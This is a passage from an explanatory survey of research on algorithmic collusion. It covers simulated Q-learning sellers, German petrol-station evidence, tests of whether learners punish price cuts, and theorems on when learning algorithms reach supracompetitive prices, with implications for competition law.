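- **The rival's current price.** Collusion remains strong even if the sellers never move together.

The last case is hard to reconcile with Murthy and Pandey's experiment, where the index fell by almost half even though sellers could see each other's current prices. Their learners each changed prices about 18,000 times, which may have been too few to find the collusive policies that Conjeaud and colleagues' sellers found. Setting prices at different times is therefore weak protection against collusion in an online market where sellers can check each other's prices at any moment.

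Petrol retailing is a rough real-world comparison for these simulations. Conjeaud and colleagues note that Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices at the same time, once a day, since 2001, and that most academic studies associate the rule with higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also publishes station prices but lets stations choose when to change them, and the policy seems to have increased competition there.

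### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence on pricing algorithms also comes from Germany. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied the country's petrol stations, which gained wide access to pricing software in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt, lasting changes in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its price. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available.

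Stations that adopt software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since a headquarters decision is less likely to reflect conditions at one station.

Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues found that in markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. Friedrich and colleagues cite an increase of 38% from the 2024 version.

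This pattern suggests that competition weakened between stations that both use the software. A rise in margins alone could have come from better demand prediction, but that should also have helped stations with no competitors and stations whose rival hadn't adopted the software. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude that adoption "may have softened competition".

The study can't show that the algorithms learned to collude, because outsiders don't know how the software works or whether it learns. A fixed rule that matches every price cut within minutes would also make price cuts pointless, and two stations with the same supplier might have received similar prices. Frick points out that margins rose gradually over a couple of years, as they would if the software were learning. But human managers took about as long to coordinate in an earlier study of petrol prices. The survey *Algorithmic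 Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set prices.

### Does training take too long?

German fuel stations change their prices about once an hour. At that rate, 850,000 periods would take 97 years, and no market stays the same for that long. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. This objection is convincing for sellers that start untrained and use tabular Q-learning in a market where prices change hourly.

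Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise well before learning is complete, though the early increase is modest. They also suggest that firms could train their algorithms in a simulation first. To test this, they gave new partners to sellers that had already learned to collude. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a seller had learned applied only to its old partner. The new pairs then recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original learning time. But a tenth of 850,000 hourly periods is still nearly ten years. The 2025 survey also describes an experiment in which collusion broke down when sellers moved from their training environment to a different market.

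A firm can adopt a collusive policy without waiting for its own algorithm to discover one. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) notes that Q-learning is too slow to learn in a live market, but that a firm might directly program the kind of rule Q-learning finds. Outside suppliers also sell self-learning pricing software to small online sellers. Language models avoid much of the delay too, because they are already trained.

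Faster learning algorithms need fewer periods, but their results are weaker. Frick's SAC sellers needed about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years of hourly prices. Their average profit gain was only about 30%, below the 40% that random pricing would give. A forced price cut was unprofitable in only 36% of tests, although profitable cuts typically gained the seller only hundredths of a percent. Sellers in successful runs did learn to respond to price cuts, but the average outcome is weak evidence that modern algorithms collude quickly.

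In the airline experiment, PPO trained on 1,000 departures, which is less than three years of a daily flight. An airline with many routes could collect that much experience sooner, but Friedrich and colleagues found that learning from several simulated markets at once hindered collusion. The objection about training time is weakest in financial trading, where agents can interact millions of times within days or even hours.

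## Whether the agents hold prices up by punishing each other

Two sellers could keep their prices high for two reasons. They may have learned that a price cut sets off a price war that costs them more than the cut earns, or they may have failed to learn that a cut would be profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious collusion.

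Why prices are high affects how long they are likely to stay high. Calvano and colleagues argued in 2020 that firms would quickly drop software that grossly failed to optimise, so high prices set by mistake would hardly concern competition authorities. High prices backed by a real threat of punishment would last even if firms switched to better software, because even a perfect optimiser would have no reason to cut them.

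### The case for a learned threat

The main evidence is the price-cut test from 2020, which economists call an impulse-response test. Forcing one seller to cut its price set off a short price war, and the cut almost always lost money. In the next period, when that seller was free to choose again, it kept its price low. The last price it had seen from its rival was still high, so Calvano and colleagues argue that it had no reason to stay low unless it anticipated the punishment.

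In 2023 they compared two ways of exploring in a market where the cheaper seller takes all the customers, each unit costs 1 and buyers pay at most 2. Some sellers chose prices at random, but less and less often over time. Others used optimistic initialisation, in which Q-table entries start far above any return the market could give. Each price such a seller tries earns less than its entry, so the entry falls and the seller moves on to another price.

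| Sellers | Random exploration | Optimistic initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | About 1.07, the lowest price above cost | Well above cost |
| Memory, but almost no weight on future profits | Competitive | High |
| Memory and a high weight on future profits | High, with over 80% of monopoly profits | High |

A seller can punish only if it remembers what its rival did, and punishment deters only a seller that cares about future profits. With random exploration, prices were high only when both conditions held. The price-cut test also showed punishment in that case, but not among optimistic learners that had no memory or ignored the future. This is good evidence that the 2020 result isn't simply a failure to learn. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the discount factor also changes the effective speed of learning, as Calvano and colleagues noted in 2020.

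Sellers' behaviour in booms also suggests that the threat of punishment holds prices up. When demand is temporarily high, undercutting wins more customers immediately, while the punishment comes later, when demand is back to normal. If only the threat keeps prices up, they should therefore be lower in booms. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports that Q-learners did cut prices in booms and kept them relatively high in downturns. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also finds that Q-learners punish price deviations, in a market simple enough for the learned policies to be readable. The most successful ones learned win-stay lose-shift, a rule that repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

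### High prices without a threat

Q-learning normally updates only the entry for the price a seller just charged, so a seller can keep undervaluing a price it no longer tries. Suppose two sellers in the market above both charge 1.8 and split one unit of demand, earning 0.4 each. One of them tried 1.7 earlier, when its rival was charging 1.6, and earned nothing. If its entry for 1.7 fell below its entry for 1.8, it won't try 1.7 again, even though it would now earn 0.7 at that price.

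John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices of this kind among sellers that had no memory or ignored future profits, so threats could not have caused them. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin also blamed insufficient exploration for what they called "seemingly collusive" outcomes. The same problem may affect the Cournot experiment that Waltman and Kaymak published in 2008. Their firms restricted output more when they had no memory and ignored the future, the opposite of what a threat would produce.

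These mistaken high prices largely disappeared when Asker and colleagues had their sellers use the all-price updates described earlier. Calvano and colleagues reply that these updates require information about the market that ordinary Q-learners don't have, and that even sellers with that information learned genuine collusion where it was feasible.

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza describe a different mechanism, which they call spontaneous coupling, between two learners without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. Because each agent's reward depends on both agents' actions, their estimation errors become correlated. When both defect, their estimates of the value of defection fall, and they can switch to cooperation at about the same time. An occasional defection against a cooperator then earns a high reward, which raises the estimated value of defection again. The estimates keep returning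 to the point where the two actions look equally good, so the agents alternate between cooperating and defecting. This cycle requires limited random exploration. Learners that explore more, or start with neutral estimates, learn to defect.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which traders colluded through either threats or mistakes, depending on market conditions. The Decoder's *AI trading bots can independently learn to coordinate for higher profits* calls the first "cartel tactics" and the second "artificial stupidity".

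### What a price war can prove

These examples show that learners can reach high prices without threats, but the sellers in the 2020 experiment had memory, valued future profits and explored at random. The dispute about these sellers is whether a price war after a price cut is evidence of a threat.

In *Artificial Collusion*, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel reduced the same market to two prices, the competitive one (low) and the monopoly one (high). That leaves 256 possible pairs of policies, few enough to check them all. Three pairs are equilibria: both sellers always charge the low price, both play grim trigger, or both play win-stay lose-shift, which here means charging the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise.

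They then constructed a pair of policies that passes the price-cut test without being an equilibrium. Both sellers charge the low price for one period after A alone has undercut, and the high price at all other times. Each earns 0.338 per period when both prices are high and 0.223 when both are low, and a seller that undercuts alone earns 0.368. If the experimenter forces A to cut its price, a one-period price war follows and then prices recover. With a discount factor of 0.95, A earns 0.368 + 0.95 × 0.223 = 0.58 over the two periods, compared with 0.66 if it had kept its price high. But A keeps charging the high price when B undercuts, so B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338.

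The example is a little weaker than it looks, because B does punish A, and forcing B to cut its price would reveal the gap. But it still proves that testing one kind of price cut by one seller can't establish an equilibrium.

Den Boer and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations with the two prices. Both sellers ended up with win-stay lose-shift in 41% of runs, grim trigger in 2.4% and constant low prices in 3.6%. The remaining 53% did not end in an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so punishing equilibria can't account for all the high prices. The simulations don't show how often this happens with 15 prices, where there are too many policies to enumerate.

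Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off aggressive price wars. Their sellers sometimes settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punished departures from those outcomes too. Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that this is still genuine collusion, since even grim trigger punishes any departure from the agreed price, including an increase. They conceded that it is puzzling that sellers learn by trial and error to punish a rival for raising its price.

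### Partners and strangers

If a seller has learned a general rule for punishing price cuts, the rule should still work against a new rival. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues gave trained sellers new rivals but let them keep learning. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn switched learning off, so the result depended only on what each seller had already learned.

Their market was almost the same, with 20 prices instead of 15. Pairs of sellers reached profit-based collusion indices between 0.70 and 0.87 in training. When the researchers matched sellers from runs that differed only in their random seed, average profits fell to about the Nash level, and more periods of play didn't restore them. Matching sellers with rivals whose costs differed from those of their training partners lowered the index by 72% on average. If the sellers could keep updating their Q-tables,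 profits eventually recovered, but too slowly to be practical in a real market.

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting. Two pairs can settle on the same high price but react differently to a price cut, so the responses a seller learned in one pair don't suit a seller from the other. This doesn't prove that the original partners weren't punishing each other, because there are many ways to punish, and one that works within a pair may not work with a seller from another.

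The researchers then let each seller see only its own last price. In some markets, especially those with higher costs, profits stayed well above the Nash level and barely changed when a seller was matched with a new partner. These sellers couldn't have been retaliating against a rival's price cut, because they never saw the rival's price.

### The 2026 audit

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, a November 2026 conference paper, Kauê Lopes de Moraes and Rodrigo De Losso ran most of these tests on one set of trained sellers. These were the 1,024 pairs described earlier, whose price-based index averaged 0.67. They switched off learning and exploration for all the tests.

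The researchers raised one seller's price to the monopoly level for one period. In 960 pairs the rival's price fell, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and prices then recovered. This rules out a response aimed specifically at undercutting, but the agents could still be punishing every departure from the usual price.

**Response to a rival that punishes price cuts.** Each seller faced a grim-trigger program that started at a cooperative price and would switch permanently to the Nash price after a price cut. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut it, and cooperation never resumed. Against nine scripted rivals, the average index was only 0.16. The sellers had therefore not learned that price cuts generally bring retaliation. But some of the cuts may have been reactions to a starting price that the seller was not used to.

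**Reactions to other prices.** Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared each seller's reaction to different rival prices with the most profitable one-period reply. The rank correlation averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84, so the sellers had not learned sensible replies across the whole range of prices. This is weaker evidence about threats, because a punishment doesn't have to be the best reply for a single period. Under grim trigger, for example, a seller charges the same low price after any departure from the collusive price.

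When both policies are fixed, each of the 225 possible pairs of last-period prices leads to exactly one next pair, so prices must end up in a repeating pattern. There could be several such patterns, but in 914 pairs of sellers (89%) every starting pair of prices led to the same one, so prices would return to it after any disturbance. To find out how much of this came from training, the researchers repeated the test with random Q-tables.

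| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of final patterns | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states leading to the most common pattern | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Returns to the earlier price after a forced cut | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods until the return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Prices usually recover even when sellers follow random policies, so a recovery is poor evidence that sellers have forgiven a rival after punishing it. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues similarly found that prices returned from every state in 92% of sessions, but they interpreted this as a robust ability to restart cooperation. The test can't be used to decide between the two readings, because two sellers playing win-stay lose-shift also return to high prices from every state, and their strategies form a genuine punishing equilibrium.

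The researchers wrote two punishing rules by hand, in the same kind of table the learners used. One punished a rival for exactly as long as it undercut, and the other punished it permanently. Both worked, so one period of memory is enough to represent a threat.

When sellers were randomly rematched with partners from other pairs, the index fell 80%, from 0.67 to 0.13, across 2,000 matchings. It fell just as far when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so the drop came from incompatible reactions to other prices rather than from disagreement about which price to charge.

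### Which price cuts pay

The most important test is whether a one-period price cut is profitable. Such a cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which confirms the 2020 finding. On average, it raised the seller's profit by 0.035 at first and lowered it by 0.208 later, after discounting.

But a seller could do more than cut its price once and return to its old policy. If its partner's policy is fixed, the seller faces a single-agent problem with 225 states, and dynamic programming can find the best plan exactly. This plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by up to 94%. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best reply, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* had reached a similar conclusion by training a new policy against a rival whose policy was fixed. The new policy exploited the rival with a more complicated strategy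 than a single price cut.

This seems to contradict the 2020 experiment, in which about half the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium and the average possible gain was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier calculation considered only a single change of price, after which the seller went back to its learned policy. If so, some of those sessions weren't equilibria, because in a Nash equilibrium a seller can't gain by switching to any other policy. If they have misread the calculation, two very similar experiments disagree about the average possible gain by a factor of almost 90.

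The training procedure explains part of the gap. The main pairs trained for a fixed two million steps, and prices were reset to a random state every 10,000 steps. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs without resets until they met the 2020 stopping rule. A one-period cut was unprofitable in all five, but the best plan still gained 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to tell whether even longer training would remove the rest.

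Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because sellers never try the plans that would be profitable. This is convincing about those plans, but it understates the effect of the price war. A Q-learner that explores only occasionally mostly tries isolated price changes, and the other seller's reaction makes those unprofitable. That could help keep two Q-learners at high prices, even though it wouldn't deter a better optimiser. The sellers therefore seem to have learned a partial deterrent rather than simply made a mistake, though it is much weaker than a cartel's threat.

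### Too many prices to learn about

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the weak deterrent to a lack of experience. As random exploration fades, sellers keep visiting the same few states, and their Q-tables hold little reliable information about other states. A finer price grid should make this worse, because it spreads the same amount of training over more states. The researchers trained another 1,024 pairs for each grid size, always for two million steps.

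| Possible prices | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.23 |

The index fell as predicted, but results from the finest grids provide very little evidence about collusion. With 200 prices, a Q-table has 200 × 200 × 200 = 8 million entries, four times the number of training steps. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58. *Artificial Collusion* calculates that this is also the most profitable of the original 15 prices against a rival that chooses at random. The sellers had probably learned little beyond how to price against each other's exploration, which would also explain why the index hardly varied from pair to pair on the two finest grids.

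Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices. If both sellers charge the same price, an index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit gain of only about 37%. The two experiments used different training schedules, so the number of prices alone doesn't determine how much sellers collude.

The audit's results all come from tabular Q-learning with one demand model and a discount factor of 0.95. The argument that fixed policies must end in a repeating pattern relies on a finite number of states, so it doesn't carry over to neural networks that take continuous prices as input. Most of the other tests would work on deep learners, but the results might differ.

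### If prices are high but there is no threat

Competition law typically targets explicit agreements between firms, so programs that learn high prices without communicating are hard to prosecute whether or not they punish each other. A learned threat of punishment would resemble the way a cartel enforces its agreement. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that without such a threat, there is less reason to treat two programs as parties to something like an agreement. High prices harm buyers just as much either way, so a rule that required proof of retaliation would miss some harmful prices. Regulators could monitor prices and margins instead, though high margins can also have innocent causes.

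Calvano and colleagues suggested in 2020 that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulation of its market. The later experiments show that such a test could easily mislead. An investigator who ran only the price-cut test might conclude that two programs had a full cartel strategy when they had only a partial deterrent. One who tested a single firm's program against unfamiliar rivals might see nearly competitive prices, even if the program charged buyers far more when competing with its usual rival. A fair test needs the programs of all the firms involved, in the versions used to set the prices.

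Checking whether a program reads its rivals' prices isn't enough either. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* reports that sellers can learn "self-punishment" schemes, which this check may miss. Eschenbaum and colleagues' results for sellers that saw only their own last price suggest the same problem. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that authorities should look for firms coordinating the design of their algorithms, for example by agreeing on what information the programs use. Such coordination could keep prices high after a change of partner, and it would leave evidence of human conduct.

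US enforcers already look at what information firms share. Hovenkamp, in *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, explains that exchanging information is usually not illegal in itself, but courts can treat it as a "plus factor" supporting other evidence of price fixing. In July 2026 the Justice Department negotiated a consent decree with the property manager Willow Bridge that restricts information exchange as well as price fixing. Such rules don't require proof that anyone's software makes threats, but they wouldn't reach two firms that independently installed ordinary Q-learners and shared no information.

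## What has been proved about when learning leads to collusion

Simulated sellers reach high prices with some settings and competitive prices with others. No number of runs can cover every case, but a theorem covers all cases that meet its assumptions. Its practical use depends on how closely real sellers meet those assumptions.

### The folk theorem

The folk theorem implies that two patient players can sustain almost any feasible pair of average rewards that gives each of them more than its minmax value. A player's minmax value is the most it can secure when the other player tries to minimize its reward. In the fishing game, this value is 1. A pair is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing or alternating between cells of the payoff table.

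The proof combines an agreed pattern of play with a punishment for leaving it. Suppose both agents hold back, and after any departure both grab for two rounds and then return to holding back. An agent that grabs gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each punishment round, so it doesn't gain overall if 2γ + 2γ² is at least 2, which means γ must be about 0.62 or more. Neither agent gains by skipping the punishment, because grabbing is the best reply to an agent that grabs.

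The classical theorem lets players remember every past round, but a learner with a finite table can't do this. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) adapt a later version for players that remember only a limited number of recent rounds. They lengthen the punishment by one round to make the equilibria strict, meaning that an agent always does worse by switching to another policy.

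When two patient sellers face the payoffs of the fishing game, the high price, the competitive price and unequal arrangements such as 4.3/1.01 are all equilibria. Any prediction about prices must therefore be based on how the sellers learn.

### From grabbing to holding back in self-play

In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Quentin Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can start by always defecting and end up cooperating. Their agents remember only the previous round and learn win-stay, lose-shift, which means cooperating only after both players have made the same move.

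Win-stay lose-shift punishes a defection with a single round of mutual defection, so it is an equilibrium only if

γ > (gain from defecting against a cooperator) / (loss from one round of mutual defection)

In the fishing game the gain and the loss are both 2, so γ would have to exceed 1 and the theorem doesn't apply. If the payoff for mutual restraint were 4 instead of 3, the gain would be 1 and the loss 3, and the theorem would apply for any γ above 1/3.

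With that change and γ = 0.6, suppose the Q-table starts with these entries, and with grabbing preferred after any round in which the agents made different moves:

| Last round | Grab | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Both grabbed | 6 | 4 |
| Both held back | 9 | 8 |

Without exploration, learning goes through three phases:

1. **Always grabbing.** Both agents grab and get 1 per round. The entry for grabbing after mutual grabbing falls from 6 towards 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. When it drops below 4, both agents hold back instead.
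2. **Alternating.** The agents now hold back together in one round and grab together in the next. Grabbing after mutual restraint earns 1, so its entry falls from 9 towards 5.3. When it drops below 8, the agents keep holding back.
3. **Holding back.** Both agents get 4 per round, and the entry for holding back after mutual restraint rises from 8 towards 4/(1 − 0.6) = 10. Nothing now leads them to change.

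Two of the starting entries have to be optimistic. The entry for holding back after mutual grabbing must start above 2.5, or the agents will never try it. The entry for holding back after mutual restraint must start above 5.3, or the agents will keep alternating. Bertrand and colleagues also require upper limits on both entries. In their simulations, violating any of these conditions prevented the agents from learning win-stay lose-shift.

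The proof also extends to agents that occasionally act at random. If exploration is rare and the learning rate α is small, there are too few random moves to disturb the order of the phases. The agents then reach a cooperative policy with high probability, in a number of steps proportional to 1/α. "Cooperative" here includes the alternating policy of the second phase, so the theorem does not guarantee permanent cooperation.

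Self-play is the most important assumption. Both agents read from the same Q-table, so without exploration they always make the same move. When one agent grabs, its copy does too, so it never learns that it could earn 5 by grabbing while the other holds back. This removes the temptation that makes the game a dilemma. Karsten Hansen and colleagues found a similar effect among sellers that run the same deterministic algorithm in a market without random demand. The sellers' internal estimates coincide after two rounds, and they move together from then on.

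Two competing firms would normally have separate Q-tables and different experience. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis, though they cite simulations in which separate learners cooperated most of the time. They also found that deep Q-learning agents moved from defection to win-stay lose-shift, again in self-play.

### Equilibria that hold learners once they arrive

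Askenazi-Golan and colleagues study Q-learners that each have their own table instead of sharing one. They prove that if the learners start close enough to a strict equilibrium and take small enough learning steps, then with high probability their preferred actions match the equilibrium forever. They prove a similar result for a family of methods that includes policy gradients.

The proof relies on the margin that makes an equilibrium strict. In the original fishing game with two-round punishment and γ = 0.9, holding back forever is worth 30. Grabbing once, going through the punishment and then holding back again is worth 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 30 = 28.6. An agent still prefers to hold back if its estimate of each value is off by less than 0.7. While neither agent's preferences change, each faces a nearly fixed environment, so ordinary Q-learning brings its estimates closer to the true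 values.

Learners can therefore settle on almost any outcome the folk theorem allows, including a monopoly price. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that algorithmic collusion is "an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning", but their theorem doesn't support so strong a claim. It also applies to always grabbing, which is a strict equilibrium because holding back lowers an agent's payoff by 1 in any round. The theorem shows that both collusion and competition can last once learners are near them. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave for future work how large a region of starting points leads to each equilibrium and how long learning takes.

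In *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, Possnig (2024) finds that whether learners can settle on the competitive outcome depends on what they observe. The model has two firms that choose quantities in a Cournot market with random price fluctuations. Each firm estimates the value of its options and gradually moves its policy towards the best one. Possnig proves that the firms settle with positive probability on an equilibrium that is stable under this process, and with probability zero on an unstable one.

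The firms see only whether a shared variable is in state A or state B, and each can choose a different quantity in each state. Consider the competitive equilibrium, in which they ignore the state and always produce the competitive quantity. Possnig's condition for it to be unstable is

|b + m| > 1

Here b is the slope of a firm's ordinary best reply, which is −1/2 for the two producers who earn x(12 − x − y) and y(12 − x − y). The term m is the effect of memory, which grows with patience and with the sum of two sensitivities: how much extra output raises the chance of moving from A to B, and how much it raises the chance of moving from B to A.

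- **The state records the last price.** A is a low price and B a high one. Extra output makes a low price likelier, so it raises the chance of moving from B to A and lowers the chance of moving from A to B by the same amount. The sum is zero, so m is zero and firms can learn to compete.
- **A low price switches the state.** A high price leaves the state as it was. Extra output now raises the chance of switching in both directions, so m is positive and can make the competitive equilibrium unstable.

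Suppose one firm produces slightly less in state A and slightly more in state B. Its rival now earns more in A. If low prices switch the state, the rival produces less in A to keep the price high and stay there, and more in B to push the price down and leave. This gives the first firm the same incentive, so the difference grows until A resembles a cartel and B a price war. If the state instead records only the last price, the rival wants to push the price in the same direction in both states, so the difference doesn't grow.

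Possnig proves that in some markets, patient firms that track the switching variable can't learn to compete, and that a collusive equilibrium exists. Whether they learn it depends on a separate stability condition, and they might cycle forever. If the firms observe the last price instead, competition is the only symmetric equilibrium in these markets. The analysis assumes that both firms track the same variable and that their value estimates become accurate. Firms would also have to choose the switching variable, which is a less obvious choice than the last price.

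### Why the worst-off agent decides

Stability alone can't determine which of several stable equilibria learners will reach. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) prove a result about which equilibrium agents reach if they explore less when they earn more.

Their agents learn in long blocks of play called epochs. Each agent holds a belief about how the others behave and plays a slightly randomised best reply to it. After an epoch, it usually tests the belief against what it observed:

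- If the observations contradict the belief, the agent draws a new belief at random.
- If they don't, the agent usually keeps the belief, but still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V).

V is the return the agent expects, f is an increasing function and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. Because ξ is below 1, an agent explores less when it expects a higher return. Wang and Wu prove that as ξ approaches 0, the agents spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria that maximise the smallest f(V) among the agents. If every agent has the same f, these are the equilibria at which the worst-off agent's expected return is highest.

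This is because one dissatisfied agent is enough to end an arrangement. Let f(V) be the average reward per round, and suppose both fishers test after nearly every epoch. The table shows roughly how many epochs pass before one of them explores.

| Average rewards | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 500 | 500,000 |
| 4.3 and 1.01 | 10 | 105 |
| 1 and 1 | 5 | 50 |

In the lopsided arrangement, the fisher earning 4.3 almost never explores, but this does little to prolong the arrangement because the other fisher explores in about one epoch in ten when ξ is 0.1. Once an agent changes its policy, the others' beliefs can fail their tests, everyone may draw new beliefs, and any equilibrium can come next. Changing ξ affects how long the agents stay at each equilibrium but not their chance of drawing each belief, so as ξ shrinks, they spend almost all their time at the equilibrium that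 takes longest to break down.

In the stag hunt, this rule would select hunting stag together. The mistake-prone learners described earlier, whose error rate didn't fall when they were doing well, mostly ended up hunting hares.

Maximising the smaller return is an attractive standard of fairness on the lake, but it leads to collusion among sellers. The two producers in the earlier example earn 16 each when they compete and 18 each when they act as a joint monopolist. A firm that departs from the monopoly output gains at most 2.25, then loses 2 in each period of competition that follows. Two periods of competition are therefore enough to deter patient firms from departing, so there is an equilibrium in which each earns close to 18. Learning selects outcomes in which the smaller profit is at least about that high, so it does not select competition at 16 each, even though that is also an equilibrium.

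Wang and Wu prove that, in Cournot markets in general, firms' learning settings can be chosen so that every outcome that persists is collusive, provided the firms are patient, remember enough and observe each other's output accurately. If the firms are also identical, these outcomes are close to monopoly. Apart from the effect of small errors in the firms' beliefs, longer memory never lowers the smallest expected profit under the selected outcome, because firms can ignore the extra information.

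An owner could also exploit the rule by making its agent harder to satisfy. Suppose A's f is half its average reward, while B's is still its full average reward. If the agents have enough memory to alternate between outcomes, the selected average rewards in the fishing game would be about 3.75 for A and 1.88 for B, because both agents are equally likely to explore at those values. A loses this advantage if B's owner does the same.

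These learners are much further from commercial software than Q-learning is. They need to know the payoffs and the rules of the market, start and end their epochs together, and restart the game repeatedly to collect data. The error rate of their tests must be far lower than the agents' exploration rate, which requires long epochs. If each of two firms has ten possible outputs, two periods of accurate observations give 10,000 histories to learn about, and three give a million. The theorem also describes the limit as exploration vanishes and doesn't guarantee how soon firms would get there.

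### High prices from learners that make no threats

In all the collusive equilibria so far, sellers respond in some way when a rival deviates. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) prove that high prices can arise without such threats even when every seller maximises its profit, at least for a natural meaning of "threat". This contradicts the usual view among economists that high prices require one or the other: a threat, or a seller that fails to maximise its profit.

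Prices end up above the competitive level when one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and a second seller chooses its own pricing to maximise its profit, provided that the second seller earns at least what it would by pricing at random. A no-regret algorithm is one that in the long run earns at least as much on average as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The result holds even if the second seller can only draw its prices from a fixed probability distribution, and so can't react to anything.

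This can happen in a simple market where two sellers have no costs, the buyer pays at most 1 and the cheaper seller makes the sale. The second seller charges 1 with probability 0.37 and otherwise draws a lower price, so that its price exceeds p with probability 0.37/p. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) likewise describes the best random pricing strategy against a learner with a strong no-regret guarantee as one that often picks very high prices.

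Against this lottery, the first seller earns p × 0.37/p = 0.37 at any price p from 0.37 up to just below 1. A tiny change to the lottery makes a price just below 1 slightly more profitable than the rest, so the algorithm settles there. The second seller then wins the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and also earns 0.37 on average. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average, whereas competition would push the price to almost nothing.

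Neither seller has a rule for punishing the other. The second seller could earn almost 1 per sale by always charging slightly less than the first, but this is a bad long-term plan because the first seller's algorithm would learn to charge less too. Ordinary adaptation therefore deters price cuts much as a threat would. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues claim only that the strategies don't "explicitly encode threats". They also prove that some such pairs of strategies lead to nearly monopoly prices and are in equilibrium, meaning that neither seller would gain by choosing a different algorithm.

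*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) shows that the result depends on the sellers using different kinds of strategy. Calibrated regret, the stricter measure it uses, takes each price a seller charged and compares it with the alternatives on only those occasions. If this regret vanishes for both sellers, prices can't stay above the competitive level. The second seller in the example fails even the simpler test, because a fixed price just below its rival's would have earned far more against the prices its rival charged. Whether it failed to maximise its profit depends on whether the calculation holds the rival's prices fixed or allows for the rival's response.

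### When sellers leave rivals out of their demand model

Many firms use a simpler method than any of these algorithms. They estimate how their own price affects their own sales, then charge the price that looks most profitable. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) proves that this method can lead to prices above the competitive level when the estimate leaves out rivals' prices.

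In one of their examples, seller 1's sales are

q₁ = 1 − p₁ + p₂/2

plus random noise, and the same holds for seller 2 with the prices exchanged. Costs are zero. The competitive price is 2/3 and the monopoly price is 1. Seller 1 fits a straight line to its own prices and sales without looking at p₂. If p₂ has stayed at 2/3, the line is 4/3 − p₁ and the best price is 2/3, which is correct. If the two prices have always moved together, the data follow 1 − p₁/2 instead. Customers then look less sensitive to price than they are, and the best price appears to be 1. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

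The sellers' prices can move together without coordination. In the model, the sellers first try random prices independently, as firms might have done before automating. Suppose both try prices around 0.5. The best reply to 0.5 is 0.625, so both raise their prices when they start using their estimates. Their records now contain a period when both prices were low and a later one when both were higher. This correlation makes demand look less sensitive to price, so both sellers raise their prices again.

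Baek and colleagues prove that prices end up above the competitive level if every seller's average starting price is below its best reply to the others' average, or if every seller's average is above its best reply. With two sellers, these conditions cover at least a quarter of the possible pairs of starting averages. When both sellers start from the same average and experiment very little, they end up at the monopoly price if that average is below 2/3, and stay where they started if it is between 2/3 and 1.

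The result is less clear-cut when histories are short. In 2,500 simulated runs with both averages at 0.66, about a quarter ended near the competitive price and most of the others near the monopoly price. Baek and colleagues also simulated rental housing in the Boston area using demand estimates from a real market. Prices again rose above the competitive benchmark, most strongly when firms began with similar prices that were all above or all below it. Because the researchers chose costs that made observed rents competitive by assumption, the simulation can't show whether actual rents are too high.

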